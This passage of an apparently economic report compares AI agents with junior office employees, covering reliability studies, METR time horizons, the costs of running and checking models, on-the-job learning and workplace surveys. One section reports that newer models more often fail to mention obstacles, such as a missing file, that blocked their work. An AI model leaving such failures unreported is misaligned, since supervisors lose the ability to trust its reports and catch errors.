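Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took their measures from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers treat reliability as several properties instead of one success rate. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest. The agents worked on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which require web browsing and file handling, and on 26 of the 50 airline customer-service tasks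 in τ-bench. The researchers left out the other 24 because an earlier audit had found errors in them.

Each agent tried every task five times. If an agent succeeds on a task with frequency $p$, its consistency score for that task is $(2p-1)^2$. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 if it succeeds 90% of the time, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Scores were low to modest for every model. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, which would make it harder for an auditor to trace how a refund came about. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can do a task in more ways.

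To measure robustness, Rabanser and colleagues reworded each request in five ways, renamed fields in the software, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. Most agents handled tool failures and renamed fields well. Rewording caused more problems, although the newest models generally did somewhat better. This weakness matters in an office, where two managers may ask for the same report in different words.

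The good results with failing tools seem to conflict with the AGIBenchmark experiment, in which open-weight models mostly broke down when a change to a record had silently failed. However, the results come from different models and different kinds of faults. An agent can easily recognize a timeout or a login error, but when a status message is ambiguous, it has to suspect a problem and look up the record.

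Predictability is how well an agent's confidence ratings, given after each task, show when it has probably failed. If the ratings are well calibrated, tasks rated at 80% succeed about 80% of the time, and newer models have clearly improved at this. If they discriminate well, successes get higher ratings than failures. An agent that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help a reviewer choose which ten of a hundred reconciliations to check. Discrimination has generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the latest models.

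Rabanser and colleagues averaged consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score and compared it with accuracy. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose substantially but reliability rose only slightly, improving moderately on customer service tasks and barely on GAIA. They kept safety out of the score because an average can hide rare but severe failures. Recent models broke fewer rules, but incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

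The finding that reliability lags behind capability needs careful interpretation, because the consistency score doesn't measure whether an agent succeeds. An agent that always succeeds on half its tasks and always fails on the rest scores a perfect 1. If its successor still always succeeds on the first half and succeeds 90% of the time on the second, the score falls to 0.82, yet pass^8 rises from 50% to about 72%, and employers would prefer the successor. A reliability score can therefore stay flat even as models become able to do much more of a junior's work unaided. The results for discrimination are harder to discount, because a supervisor who can't tell good output from bad has to check all of it.

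The study also used only one software setup for each benchmark, and it predates Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6. Its distinction between assisting workers and replacing them still applies. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a good assistant to a junior employee who reviews all its work, but it can't replace that employee unless somebody else does the reviewing.

### How small slips add up

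Long tasks give an agent more opportunities to go wrong. If each step has a 99% chance of success and a single error ruins the result, an agent will complete a 100-step task correctly 0.99¹⁰⁰ of the time, or about 37%. People who doubt that agents will take over whole jobs often use this arithmetic, which is correct given those assumptions.

It assumes that nobody ever fixes a mistake. Let $s$ be the chance of a slip at each step and $r$ the share of slips that the agent notices and repairs. The chance of a correct result after $n$ steps is then

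$$P = \left(1 - s(1-r)\right)^n$$

If the agent slips on 1% of steps ($s$) and repairs 90% of those slips ($r$), one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error, and the agent finishes 100 steps correctly about 90% of the time. It would do equally well if it made a tenth as many slips and repaired none. To raise its success rate to 95%, it would have to repair about 19 slips in 20.

Training can raise $r$. In Surge AI's experiment with office tasks, the share of software attempts in which the model properly tested its changes roughly doubled, although no reward depended on testing. But an agent can repair only the errors it notices. When GPT-5.2 reported ten orders as the complete list for November, its later steps may all have been sound given that list. More steps would not have exposed the error unless the model had counted the orders in one of them.

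Some tasks have built-in checks that help an agent catch its mistakes. In double-entry bookkeeping, debits must equal credits, so the agent can detect some posting errors by comparing the totals. A memo recommending what to do about a late supplier has no such check. Of two equally long tasks, the one with built-in checks should therefore be much easier to automate, even without counting the help those checks give in training.

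### METR's time horizons

The best-known measurements of long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its suite contained 228 tasks at the start of 2026, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled people attempt a task under timed conditions, and the average of their successful times becomes its length. Where no such times exist, researchers estimate the length. METR then has agents attempt the tasks and fits a curve for each model:

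$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$. At $t = h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The parameter $\beta$ sets how quickly this chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

A ten-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person ten hours, and agents usually finish them several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares its task lengths to the time a new hire or an outside contractor would need, rather than an employee who knows the project well, because the people it timed had little background on the project. That makes the measure more relevant to junior jobs than most, although these people averaged about five years of experience. The tasks were self-contained, and a program could score them. Agents do worse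 when tasks are messier or when people judge the whole result.

In February 2026, METR first estimated the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours. METR (2026) then corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the estimate to 11 hours 59 minutes. The 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reported a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 50% horizon and did not take the exact number literally (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's task suite had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Of the 31 that took eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five. When METR left out publicly available tasks, the 50% horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes.

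By May, METR was warning that its task suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) adds that some of the new tasks require judgement, and that models did much worse on those. When asked to design new tests for AI, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

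Both patterns of failure can appear in a single model's results. On tasks near GPT-5's time horizon of about two hours, the agent always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and varied from run to run on the rest. Its pass^8, the chance that all eight runs of a task succeed, would be at least about 33%. If it had a 50% chance of success on every run of every task, its pass^8 would be 0.4%.

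### A constant rate of failure

Ord, whose calculations about RL compute appear earlier, has also proposed a simple model of long tasks. Suppose an agent runs the same small risk of fatal error in every minute of human working time, whatever has happened before. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. With a risk of $\lambda$ per minute, the chance of finishing a task of length $t$ is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Setting this equal to 0.5 and then to 0.8 gives

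$$T_{50} = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}, \qquad T_{80} = \frac{\ln 1.25}{\lambda}, \qquad \frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}} = \frac{0.223}{0.693} \approx 0.32$$

The model thus predicts that the 80% horizon will be about a third of the 50% horizon. tdo (2025) posted METR's figures for both GPT-5 horizons in *tdko's Shortform*, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports both for Opus 4.5. The predictions and ratios in this table are calculated from those figures.

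| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ord's prediction for 80% | Actual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 1 h 33 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (corrected) | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 3 h 51 min | 0.10 |

All three models did much worse than predicted. They failed more often on short tasks than a constant failure rate would imply, given how well they did on long ones.

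Part of the gap probably comes from the measurement. METR found that a few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When it replaced every Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, the 50% horizon dropped to nine hours and the 80% horizon rose to over two hours. The human times are also noisy, with individual attempts often off by a factor of up to three. Correcting for that noise brought the ratio to between 0.17 and 0.23 under several curves, closer to Ord's figure but still below it.

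The thirds that METR observed for GPT-5 are a plausible explanation for the rest. If some tasks suit a model and others don't, the long tasks it completes are mainly those that suit it, and its average rate of failure appears to fall as tasks get longer. Repair would have a similar effect. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons without assuming a fixed relation between human time and difficulty. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, whereas a constant rate of failure would make them about fifteen times as risky. Ord's model is a useful baseline, but human working time is too crude a measure of how many chances an agent has to fail.

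The choice of curve matters most at the success rates that firms want. Ord's formula and METR's fitted curve start from the same 50% horizon for Opus 4.6, but the formula gives a 99% horizon of about ten minutes, while the curve gives about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and any faulty tasks would heavily affect the result.

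It does expect higher success rates to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar speeds. If horizons double every four months, a ratio of one to ten means the 80% horizon reaches any given length about 13 months after the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon would reach that length about two years after the 50% horizon on Ord's formula, and nearly four years after it on METR's curve. So if the trend holds, imperfect reliability delays the automation of a given software task by a few years rather than preventing it. That is a large assumption, and it would fail if progress hit a ceiling like those seen in some RL runs.

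### Horizons outside the benchmark

Task length predicts success much less well when the kind of work varies. A simple compounding model can't explain why success fell with task length in GDPval but not on the Remote Labor Index. On the Remote Labor Index, whether a project involved 3D modelling or code probably mattered more than how many hours it took. A firm that sorted its junior work by length alone would therefore give models some short tasks they can't do and keep some long tasks they could do.

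AI companies have begun to publish success rates for the tasks their own staff delegate to AI agents, as in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that serve models to users. These averages cover very different kinds of work.

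*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such data with METR's. Naam estimates that, for the same models, 80% horizons in real work were 33 times shorter at OpenAI and 41 times shorter at Google than one would expect from METR-style tests. His figures for the best models on 1 September imply real horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes, against 26.7 hours on the benchmark scale. If he is roughly right, benchmark horizons are a very poor guide to how long an agent can work in a company without supervision.

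The size of the gap is doubtful. Naam did not have METR measurements for these models, so he estimated them from an index of other benchmark scores. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete as requested. If 15% of what employees delegate is impossible, an agent must succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and if more than 20% is impossible, the agent can't reach 80% at any task length. But impossible requests are a normal part of office work. A good trainee explains why the task can't be done, and pass-or-fail scoring counts that as a failure.

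### Failures that nobody mentions

Whether an agent comes back in that way affects how much damage its errors do. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that the two models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra had. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

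The new models behaved better than their predecessor on some measures but worse on this one, so reliability should not be treated as a single quantity that rises with each release. The remedy is encouraging because it needed no new training. But someone had to notice the omissions and write the instructions, and a firm with its own software and habits may have to repeat that work.

The failures that matter most to a supervisor are the ones a model doesn't flag. Suppose one model fails on 10% of invoices but flags nine in ten of those failures, while another fails on 3% and flags none. The first leaves one unflagged bad posting per hundred invoices, and the second leaves three. The first also sends nine invoices per hundred back for a person to handle. Which model is better depends on the cost of checking, but the one with the higher success rate can easily be more dangerous to leave unsupervised.

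### How often people fail

Premise 4 compares a model's residual error with a junior employee's, so checking it requires a figure for the employee's error. The studies above include some measurements of people, but none of junior office staff.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, individual human raters answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is below the single-try scores of the best models. That figure is inflated because Kelly and colleagues had already removed questions that fewer than three of four people solved; before that, the raters scored 80.3%. However, the raters worked without calculators, search or copy and paste, all of which a clerk would have. They also answered each question only once. If a rater's errors were random, a 90.8% success rate would give 16 correct answers in a row only 21% of the time, but nobody tested this.

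METR's standard analysis uses only people's successful attempts to determine how long a task takes, though its data also include failed ones. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included the failed attempts, which raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47% but hardly changed how fast they grow. The usual figures therefore make models look somewhat weaker relative to people than they are.

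METR mentions research estimating that people fail at very simple tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time, though it used that range only to choose a setting for one of its alternative curves. Taken at face value, the range implies that people's errors compound over long tasks as machines' errors do. Someone who made mistakes on 1% of steps and never corrected them would finish a 100-step task correctly 37% of the time, the same as the agent in the earlier example. People do complete long reconciliations, presumably because they or their colleagues catch most of the mistakes.

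The relevant test would therefore give a trainee and a model the same invoices and tools, have each check their work, and count the errors that remain. None of these studies measured this for trainees, so they can't establish whether a model's error rate is above or below a junior employee's. They do show that the best models now make few mistakes on simple, well-defined questions, and that agents still fail in ways that are hard to predict.

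## The cost of running, checking and teaching a model compared with a junior employee

Premise 5 is that the total cost of using a model falls below the cost of employing a junior. A test of this premise has to include the costs of running the model, checking its work and redoing its failures, as well as the cost of errors that nobody catches.

### The cost of one task

Suppose a firm gives a model one task, such as reconciling a supplier's invoices for the month. An employee checks the result, and if the check finds a failure, someone redoes the task by hand. The expected cost is

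$$C = m + v + (1-p)\,d\,w + (1-p)(1-d)\,L$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *m* | Running the model once | $31 |
| *v* | Checking the result | $50 |
| *p* | Chance that the model succeeds | 65% |
| *d* | Share of failures the reviewer catches | 90% |
| *w* | Redoing the task | $200 |
| *L* | Loss from a failure nobody catches | $2,000 |

With these illustrative figures, the model costs $31 to run and $50 to check. Redoing the failures that the reviewer catches adds $63 on average, and the failures that the reviewer misses add $70, for a total of $214. That is slightly more than the $200 a junior costs, but a junior's work also needs checking and sometimes fails. A junior who succeeds 90% of the time and gets the same check costs $200 + $50 + $18 + $20 = $288. The model saves the firm $74 per task even though it fails three and a half times as often as the junior.

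That result depends heavily on the cost of a mistake. At these figures, a failure costs $380 on average whether the model or the junior makes it, so the model costs the same as the junior if it succeeds about 46% of the time. If a missed failure costs $10,000 instead of $2,000, the model costs $494 and the junior $368. Their costs are equal when *L* is about $5,000. A firm would therefore have more reason to use this model for internal summaries than for payments to suppliers.

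The cost of checking affects the comparison only if the model's work and the junior's need different checks, which they may. The model loses its advantage if finding its errors takes $124 of a supervisor's time while finding the junior's still takes $50. It also loses its advantage if its errors look more plausible and the reviewer catches only 70% of them, which raises the model's cost to $340.

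A firm also saves money on very reliable workers because it can stop checking them. In this example, a $50 check saves money only when the failure rate is above about 3%. A model that succeeded 99% of the time would cost $51 per task without the check and $85 with it.

The formula treats all failures as equally serious, and assumes that reviewers never reject good work and that whoever redoes the task gets it right. A failed draft often has usable parts, so fixing it may cost less than starting again. The formula also omits the cost of connecting the model to the firm's software and of recruiting and managing the junior. It keeps success rates fixed, which is unrealistic for someone in the first year of a job.

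### GDPval's estimate of trying a model first

Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the cost of a similar arrangement for the tasks in GDPval. An expert runs the model, reviews the result, and does the task themselves if the result isn't good enough. Experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task, worth $361 at the median wage for the occupation. They took 109 minutes, worth $86, to review a model's version.

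GPT-5 cost about $0.76 per task to run, compared with $361 for the expert, which makes it 474 times cheaper if nobody checks its work. But its work was good enough only 39% of the time. If someone reviews one attempt, at a cost of $86, and the expert redoes the task when the attempt fails, the expected cost is about $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361, or $307, which is only 1.18 times cheaper than the expert. GPT-4o succeeded 12.5% of the time, so using it with a review cost more than having the expert do the work alone.

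If the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, the expected cost falls to about $222, a 1.63-fold saving. This assumes that every attempt has the same 39% chance of success. Agents fail some tasks every time, though, and on those the expert would keep reviewing attempts without ever getting a usable one. Patwardhan and colleagues note that the estimate could also understate the saving, since a professional would improve the request after each failure and get quicker at reviewing.

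Under either arrangement, trying the model saves money once it succeeds more than about 24% of the time, which is the cost of a run and a review divided by the cost of the expert's work. GPT-5.5's success rate of 84.9% is far above that. At the same wages and review times, reviewing and repairing its work would cost about $141 per task, before running costs. But even a flawless model could cut the cost only about fourfold if checking each result still took $86 of an expert's time. Beyond some point, a firm saves more by making review quicker than by buying a better model.

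The comparison is with an experienced worker. Suppose instead that a beginner does the task for $200, needs the same review, and has one task in ten redone by an expert. The average cost would then be $322 per task. On these assumptions, GPT-5 cost about as much as the beginner in 2025, and GPT-5.5 would cost less than half as much as the beginner. The calculation favors the model because it leaves out the time a manager would spend writing instructions as complete as GDPval's.

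In the earlier formula, this analysis amounts to setting *d* to 100%, meaning the reviewer catches every failure. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge leaving out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Slightly under 2% of GPT-5's deliverables were catastrophic. If reviewers missed one in ten of those, the $54 saved per task with a single attempt would disappear if each missed catastrophe cost about $30,000. That cost is plausible for a wrong diagnosis but much too high for a rude email. They also left out the review that human work normally gets and the chance that the human's work is bad, and both omissions make the model look worse by comparison.

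### What agents cost to run

Agents that work through large folders of files cost much more than GPT-5's 76 cents. In Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), the average cost per task in June ranged from about 4 cents for DeepSeek V4 Flash to more than $31 for Claude Fable 5. The example above uses Fable 5's cost for *m*. The tasks come from four simulated projects, each lasting several weeks, with thousands of emails, chat messages and documents. By July, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Fable 5 cost $22.30 per task, and Claude Opus 5 on its "high" setting scored better for $10.41. Using $10.41 for *m* lowers the example's total from $214 to $193.

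Success rates matter more than that, since raising *p* from 65% to 75% would save $38 per task, more than the whole cost of running the model. A 65% success rate is also generous for this kind of work. Fable 5 had the highest rubric score on AA-Briefcase in June but met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. At that success rate, the formula gives a cost of about $450 per task. However, a supervisor would normally repair a nearly complete draft instead of discarding it, and many missed criteria would cost far less than $2,000.

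AA-Briefcase also suggests that checking gets harder as models improve. Weaker models often submitted an unusable file or none at all, which is easy to spot. Stronger models more often missed a requirement, sometimes one hidden in the source files. To notice a hidden requirement was missed, a reviewer has to read those files, which is a large part of the job the firm wanted to hand over.

Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, which covers a wider range of professional work, lists the total cost of running each model on version 1 of the exam, which has 147 public tasks. The costs per task below are calculated from those totals, and the last column adds $50 for checking each attempt.

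| Model | Pass rate | Running cost per task | Running cost per pass | Cost per pass with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.2% | $9.12 | $24 | $155 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34.2% | $7.48 | $22 | $168 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 25.0% | $0.14 | $0.57 | $201 |
| GPT-5.5 | 26.6% | $4.10 | $15 | $203 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 25.7% | $29.52 | $115 | $309 |

A single attempt by Opus 5.5 costs 65 times as much to run as one by GPT-6 Luna, but Opus 5.5 is cheaper once checking is included, because only a quarter of Luna's work passes and someone has to find it. Snorkel AI warns that the version of Fable 5 it accessed may have been weaker than the published model. The best models now pass about 47% of version 1.1, which would further lower the cost of checking per pass.

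The exam needs no human checker, because a program compares each result with a hidden reference. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, 2026) attributes the gap between benchmark scores and economic use largely to benchmarks that don't measure sustained, valuable work. The table suggests that the cost of checking is another cause, since a firm has no reference for a task that nobody has done yet and must pay to have the result checked.

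The Center for AI Safety capped spending on the Remote Labor Index at $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The average project had taken a freelancer about 29 hours, so $150 is about $5 per hour of human work. But Fable 5 produced acceptable work on only 15.8% of projects. If it had spent its full budget every time, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, or $33 per hour of human work. Opus 4.8, with the $50 cap and an 8.3% success rate, would have cost about $600 per acceptable project. These figures are upper limits on model spending, because many projects finished under the cap, but they exclude the cost of the human judges, whom the Center could not replace with an automated judge.

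### Whether running costs will stay high

Ord expects the cost of running models to remain a burden, because much of the gain from RL comes from longer reasoning. In his example from the first reasoning models, the chain of reasoning grew about 30 times longer. A developer can spread the one-time cost of training over millions of users, but the extra reasoning adds to the cost of every task.

Epoch AI replies that the price of a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. For example, in April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds the same five- to tenfold range across tests of knowledge,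 reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. An earlier Epoch AI study found that prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year, but it measured the price per token and ignored how many tokens a reasoning model writes.

The exam results above include an even steeper drop in cost. GPT-5.5's full run cost $602, while GPT-6 Luna came within two points of its pass rate for $21. Such cases call for caution because, according to Epoch AI, developers often train small, cheap models to imitate the output of large ones, and these models do better on benchmarks than their general ability would suggest. They also seem more brittle, so a firm that switched to the cheap model might save money but face unexpected failures.

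For junior work, Epoch AI's argument is stronger than Ord's. Reconciling invoices doesn't get harder each year, so once a model can do it, later models will do it for less. Ord's concern applies more to firms that always want the newest model at its highest setting. Total bills can grow even as prices fall. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, was doubling roughly every month.

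But the dispute matters less to an employer than to an AI company. In the $214 example, a tenfold fall in running costs saves $28, and another tenfold fall saves less than $3. The other $183 is the cost of checking and mistakes. Cheaper attempts would reduce that cost only if the firm could use them to improve reliability, for instance by paying for a second model to review the first one's work. This works well when a program can test the result, and less well when both models are likely to miss the same hidden requirement.

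### A trainee improves and a model starts again

A supervisor who corrects a trainee's reconciliation expects not to repeat the correction next month. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, thinks the lack of this kind of learning is the main reason large firms haven't put AI at the centre of their work. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he describes spending more than a hundred hours building AI tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks. His human editors had also started out imperfect, but they noticed what he and his audience liked and adjusted, whereas with the model he could only rewrite its instructions.

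Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving written notes to the next one. No notes, however good, would let a beginner play well on the first try. He grants that models learn within a session. After he rejected a paragraph and showed the model his own version, its next suggestions improved, but the improvement was lost when the session ended.

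Patel concluded that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that even with no further progress, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years. Patel estimated a 50% chance that by 2032 a model would be able to learn a white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person.

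People who expect faster automation have several replies, the simplest being that the model can rely on its notes. Notes suit rules like "this supplier bills freight separately", but they are a poor way to record what a manager means by a clear summary, and they lose information. Patel found that a coding agent would undo an improvement he had worked out with it, because its summary of the session left out the reason for the change.

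A developer could instead let the model reread the full record in one session that lasts as long as the job. This preserves examples that a summary would drop, but it costs more as the record grows, and current models gain less from each additional example. The developer could also retrain the model regularly on its own work, using the manager's corrections as the score. That would be closest to how a person learns, but RL needs far more attempts than a trainee does, and a manager may correct only a few reports a week. The model would also need to judge its own work accurately, or it would learn to repeat its mistakes.

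Patel's comparison doesn't fully answer a further objection, that a developer can train a model to use Excel once and then sell it to every firm, so it hardly matters if the training is wasteful. In a later essay, reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argues that if models soon learn on the job, training them in such skills beforehand will prove pointless, and if they don't, human-level AI is not close. He may be right about human-level AI, but a model doesn't have to be that general to take over invoice processing, and much of what an accounts trainee learns in the first year is the same at every firm. Patel's argument is strongest for what differs between firms, such as house style, unreliable records and the preferences of particular managers.

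A model that did learn on the job could change the comparison quickly. A trainee's experience stays with the trainee, but Patel notes that copies of such a model could pool what they learned, so a correction made in one office would improve the work in all of them.

### Practice at an obscure board game

Epoch AI has used *Earthborne Rangers*, a little-known board game about exploring a wilderness, to try to measure how well AI agents learn from experience. The agent plays the same opening segment repeatedly and can take notes, but only its final games count. There are 21 objectives, and one playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours.

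In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over as many as 30 playthroughs. An expert could reach 20 objectives, and all three stayed far below that. They kept choosing similar sets of cards instead of experimenting, although most of their games were free practice. Even a guide with an experienced player's advice added only 2 to 3.5 objectives. (A more explicit guide later helped more.)

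The result did not hold for long. In October, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra had achieved a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card, a trick the best human player had also found. Epoch AI then banned the card because it let players avoid most of the planning the game was supposed to test. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* now reports that since Astra's release, leading models have scored above the median human on average and have occasionally matched the best human.

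A model may score well because it started out better rather than because it learned, so Epoch AI compares an agent that plays eight practice games before its two scored games with one that gets no practice. When outside auditors examined the test in July, practice made no measurable difference or lowered scores. By October, leading models were learning from practice through notes. Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three.

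It is still a limited kind of learning. Extending the run to 18 games added little, but people are supposed to keep improving over dozens. The auditors found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. They also argued that the setup held the models back, so the models' true ability may be higher. Learning a new environment quickly is a related skill, and the best models may already be better at it than people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to solve unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Both tests give clear feedback within minutes or hours, whereas a junior may wait weeks to hear that a client disliked a report and may never hear why.

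Most tests of office work don't measure this skill. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, the tasks in a project build on one another week by week, but the model starts each one without its own earlier work. A trainee in week six, by contrast, would remember which spreadsheet was wrong in week two.

In the cost example, the junior can become cheaper than the model with experience. Suppose that after a year of learning about the firm, the junior succeeds 97% of the time and works fast enough that a task costs $140 instead of $200. With the same check, the junior's total falls from $288 to about $201, which is less than the model's $214. But the developer may have released a better model by then. If the new model succeeds 90% of the time, its total is $119. New releases have brought very large gains in the past two years, so a firm that waits for its junior to become cheaper than the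 model may find that a newer model costs less again.

### The junior as an investment

A firm that hires a junior also acquires a possible senior. Suppose a trainee does one task each working day, or 250 a year, and costs $74 more per task than the model. Over three years of training, the firm pays an extra $55,500. Suppose that promoting the trainee then saves $30,000 a year compared with hiring an experienced outsider. If the new senior stays for five years, the firm gains $150,000, so the investment pays off as long as there is at least a 37% chance of that happening. If seniors usually leave after two years, the gain is $60,000 and the firm barely breaks even. (These sums ignore interest and the trainee's improvement during training.)

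Economists knew long before AI that firms have less reason to train employees who may leave. Much of what a trainee learns is useful to other employers, who can hire the trainee without having paid for the training, so every firm would rather its competitors did the teaching. Routine work has helped to solve this problem, because beginners who prepare documents or check invoices produce something of value while they learn.

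Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo modelled this bargain in *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (2017) and have since applied the idea to AI. In their model, the novice can't pay cash for training and could leave as soon as it is complete, so the expert teaches gradually and the novice works in return. If an AI model does the same routine work for a few dollars, the novice's labour is worth less and the expert has less reason to teach. AI may also make a fully trained expert more productive, which makes training more valuable to the novice. But the novice can't pay for training now with future earnings, so the bargain may fail even when training would leave both better off.

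Enrique Ide's *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) examines how automating entry-level work affects later generations. In his model, beginners acquire skills by working with experienced people and later pass them on. Automation raises output immediately, but fewer people then acquire the skills, which can slow long-run growth. An AI assistant that gives beginners expert advice can offset some of this loss, but it can also make the loss worse by giving them less reason to learn the skills themselves.

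These economic models show how firms could save money on each task and still end up with too few experienced workers. They can't show that this is happening, and their results depend on what senior workers will be worth in ten years. If AI models can do senior work by then, a firm that trained people for it will have wasted much of the money it spent on training. If they can't, firms will need people to check the models' output, and those people will have to learn the work somewhere. The $214 estimate assumes a reviewer who catches 90% of failures for $50. With a less experienced reviewer who catches 70%, the same AI model costs $340 per task, which is more than the junior employee it replaced.

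## What firms, practitioners and forecasters report

Firms have so far dealt with unreliable agents mostly by supervising them closely. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. In 68% of the 86 surveyed systems that already had real users, either in full production or in a pilot, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes. An agent that opened each invoice, purchase order and delivery record separately would reach ten steps before it had read the documents for six invoices.

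The teams that build these systems told Pan and colleagues that they chose this limit, giving up some capability to keep control. They named reliability as their biggest difficulty. About three-quarters relied mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work, and a similar share used no formal benchmark. Just over half of the systems served the firm's own employees, partly because mistakes do less harm there than in front of customers. Typical jobs in the interviews included preparing requests for insurers to approve a treatment and sorting reports of software faults. Even the systems that customers used generally supported an expert, who checked the result.

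Seventy percent of the teams wrote instructions for an existing model instead of training one themselves, because writing instructions takes fewer examples and makes it easier to switch when a better model comes out. Any RL behind these agents therefore mostly took place at the model developers. Switching still caused problems for one team, which kept running an old model because a newer one broke its workflow.

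These percentages are rough. Respondents could skip questions, and several published figures rest on 50 to 70 answers, so their margins of error exceed ten points. Pan and colleagues recruited through conferences, an online course and their own professional networks, and they focused on systems that had reached users, so failed projects are mostly missing. They advise against reading the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The survey closed before today's leading models were released. Pan and colleagues plan to audit deployed systems directly, but they don't appear to have repeated the survey in 2026.

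### A quarter less time on a small share of the work

The best figures on ordinary workplaces come from the Real-Time Population Survey, a nationally representative online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, up from 33% in August 2024. Weekly use is lower, at 39.2% of employed adults in the second quarter of 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* Workers used AI during 6.3% of all working hours and saved time equal to 2.2% of all working hours.

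In Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, workers who used AI in the past week estimate how many extra hours the same work would have taken without it. The figures imply that 6.3 hours of work with AI would otherwise have taken 8.5, a saving of about a quarter. Someone who uses AI and works 40 hours a week saves a little over two hours. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports similar savings, with 56% of recent users saying they saved two hours or less. The two surveys ask nearly the same question, though, so any tendency of workers to overestimate would affect both.

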